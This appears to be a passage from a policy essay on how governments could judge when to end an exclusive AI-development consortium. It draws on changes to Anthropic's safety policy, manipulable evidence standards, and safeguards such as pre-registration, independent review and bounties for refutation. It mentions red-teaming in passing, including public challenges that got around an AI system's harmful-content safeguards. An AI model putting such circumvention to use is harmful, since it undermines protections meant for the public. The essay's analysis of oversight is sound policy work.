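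Anthropic announced the change, which counts in its favour. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Such a redefinition would also have been much harder for outsiders to spot.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. The company may well be right that pausing alone is pointless, but its critics may also be right, since that problem was foreseeable in 2023 and people who relied on the pledge had no way to hold the company to it.

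In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It still accepts that some delay probably occurred, because the company had mentioned one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

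A party that sets its own condition can also choose one that barely constrains it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) gives Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period as an example. He supposes that six more generations might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

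A consortium has no competitors, so it could not use Anthropic's argument that being the only developer to keep a promise is pointless. But every developer could use that argument once exclusive development ends. Governments should therefore not count voluntary pledges as evidence that developers will keep using the consortium's alignment method.

### Standards that nothing could meet

Setting an exit standard that nobody can meet is as much a manipulation as cheating to get approval. It also looks more respectable, because the person setting the standard appears careful. People who discuss gaming usually mean cheating by a developer.

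One way to detect a standard that no evidence could meet is to ask its defenders to name, in advance, evidence that would satisfy them. "Absolute certainty that no future system will fail" is not an adequate answer, because no evidence could provide it. "More research" is also inadequate unless they say what the research would have to find.

It must also be possible to gather the evidence while the monopoly lasts. In the earlier example, a track record alone would have required 60,000 developer-years without a catastrophe. A defender of the monopoly could name that figure precisely, but nobody could reach it while the law allowed only one developer. It would also be impossible to show how twenty competing companies behave above the limit before any of them may work there.

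A demanding standard may be sincere. Someone who gives full weight to future generations will accept almost no added risk. A researcher may also be unable to say what evidence would be enough, because the field lacks a theory of how training carries over to new situations. Inventing a test to appear reasonable would be dishonest, so failing to name any evidence does not prove bad faith.

Someone who cannot say what evidence would be sufficient is defending a permanent ban rather than an exit criterion. That is a legitimate position, and Finke notes that some authors openly argue that nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI. Governments can debate a permanent ban on its merits, but they should not adopt one by accident because every proposed test proved insufficient. A sincere sceptic can usually at least name the missing knowledge, such as a theory that correctly predicts the failures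 of the next generation of models.

Governments can also check whether people apply their standard consistently. Ending exclusive development may reasonably require more evidence than the consortium's next training run, but both decisions depend on whether the alignment method works. An official is probably protecting the monopoly if they call the evidence for the method hopeless when outsiders want to use it but adequate when the consortium wants to build a more powerful system.

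Supporters of AI development should answer the same question. Amodei writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He should say in advance what evidence would change the company's mind.

### Safeguards against gaming

Fixing criteria in advance makes it harder to add or drop conditions later, and in Henry and Ottaviani's model it benefits both sides. But tests go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because they might miss new risks or be too strict, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The same revision downgraded a threshold for autonomous abilities, so that a model reaching it would face more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that such abilities didn't yet require those safeguards. That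 may have been a sensible correction, but when a company changes criteria in a way that benefits itself, outsiders find it hard to tell whether it was correcting a mistake or serving its own interests.

Governments could let the tests change but keep the claim, the acceptable risk and the procedure for changing tests the same. Someone with no stake in the outcome should approve each change, and it should affect only future applications. Governments should also publish every revision with the changes marked, as Anthropic did for the three versions of its policy that followed version 3.0 within about three months.

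A precise goal with a deadline is easier to judge than a general promise. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do this at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and graded the result, and a consortium should not be allowed to do all three.

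Letting opponents of opening choose the tests transfers to them the advantage that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, because they could pick tests that sound methods often fail. Governments should therefore let each side choose some of the tests and see all the results. If a supporter's test let many unsafe methods through, an opponent would have a strong reason to add one that caught them. This works only if somebody can find such a test and opponents have enough access to run it.

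Full disclosure prevents the consortium from hiding failed runs. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. The consortium could likewise register each alignment experiment before starting it, so that a missing result would be obvious. But disclosure does not fix badly chosen tests, since the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example discloses everything and still wins 60% of the time.

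Some details would also be too dangerous to publish. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of a risk report and publish their opinion on whether the company was right to withhold the rest. They cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. A consortium could usefully copy this arrangement for its secrets. However, Anthropic selects the reviewers, and its leaders decide whether a report meets the conditions for a compulsory review. Governments should make both decisions for a consortium.

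Rewards for refutation give people a reason to look for evidence the consortium would rather not find, and they work better when anyone can take part. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers in ten cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A reward offered only to a small, approved group could have made the system look much safer than it was.

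Rewards can also bias the evidence. If governments pay only for evidence of danger, they will hear about many flaws but learn little about which ones matter. They should also pay people who show that a reported flaw is not real, that someone staged an incident, or that a test rejects methods known to be sound.

Anyone who refuses to open development should have to give reasons. The smallpox commissions had to list the measures that would satisfy them, but a determined official could still produce a new list every year. The first refusal should contain every condition, and officials should be able to add another only in response to new evidence, such as an unexplained incident. Finke suggests that the consent of some designated signatories could be enough to move an agreement to its next phase, which would stop a single state from blocking that move forever.

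If officials refuse without giving reasons, the case should go to a different panel. Development should not open automatically, because anyone who wanted that would then gain by preventing the first panel from finishing its work. Officials who approve opening should also explain in writing why they accept each remaining doubt, so that later investigators can tell whether they overlooked a warning or knowingly took the risk.
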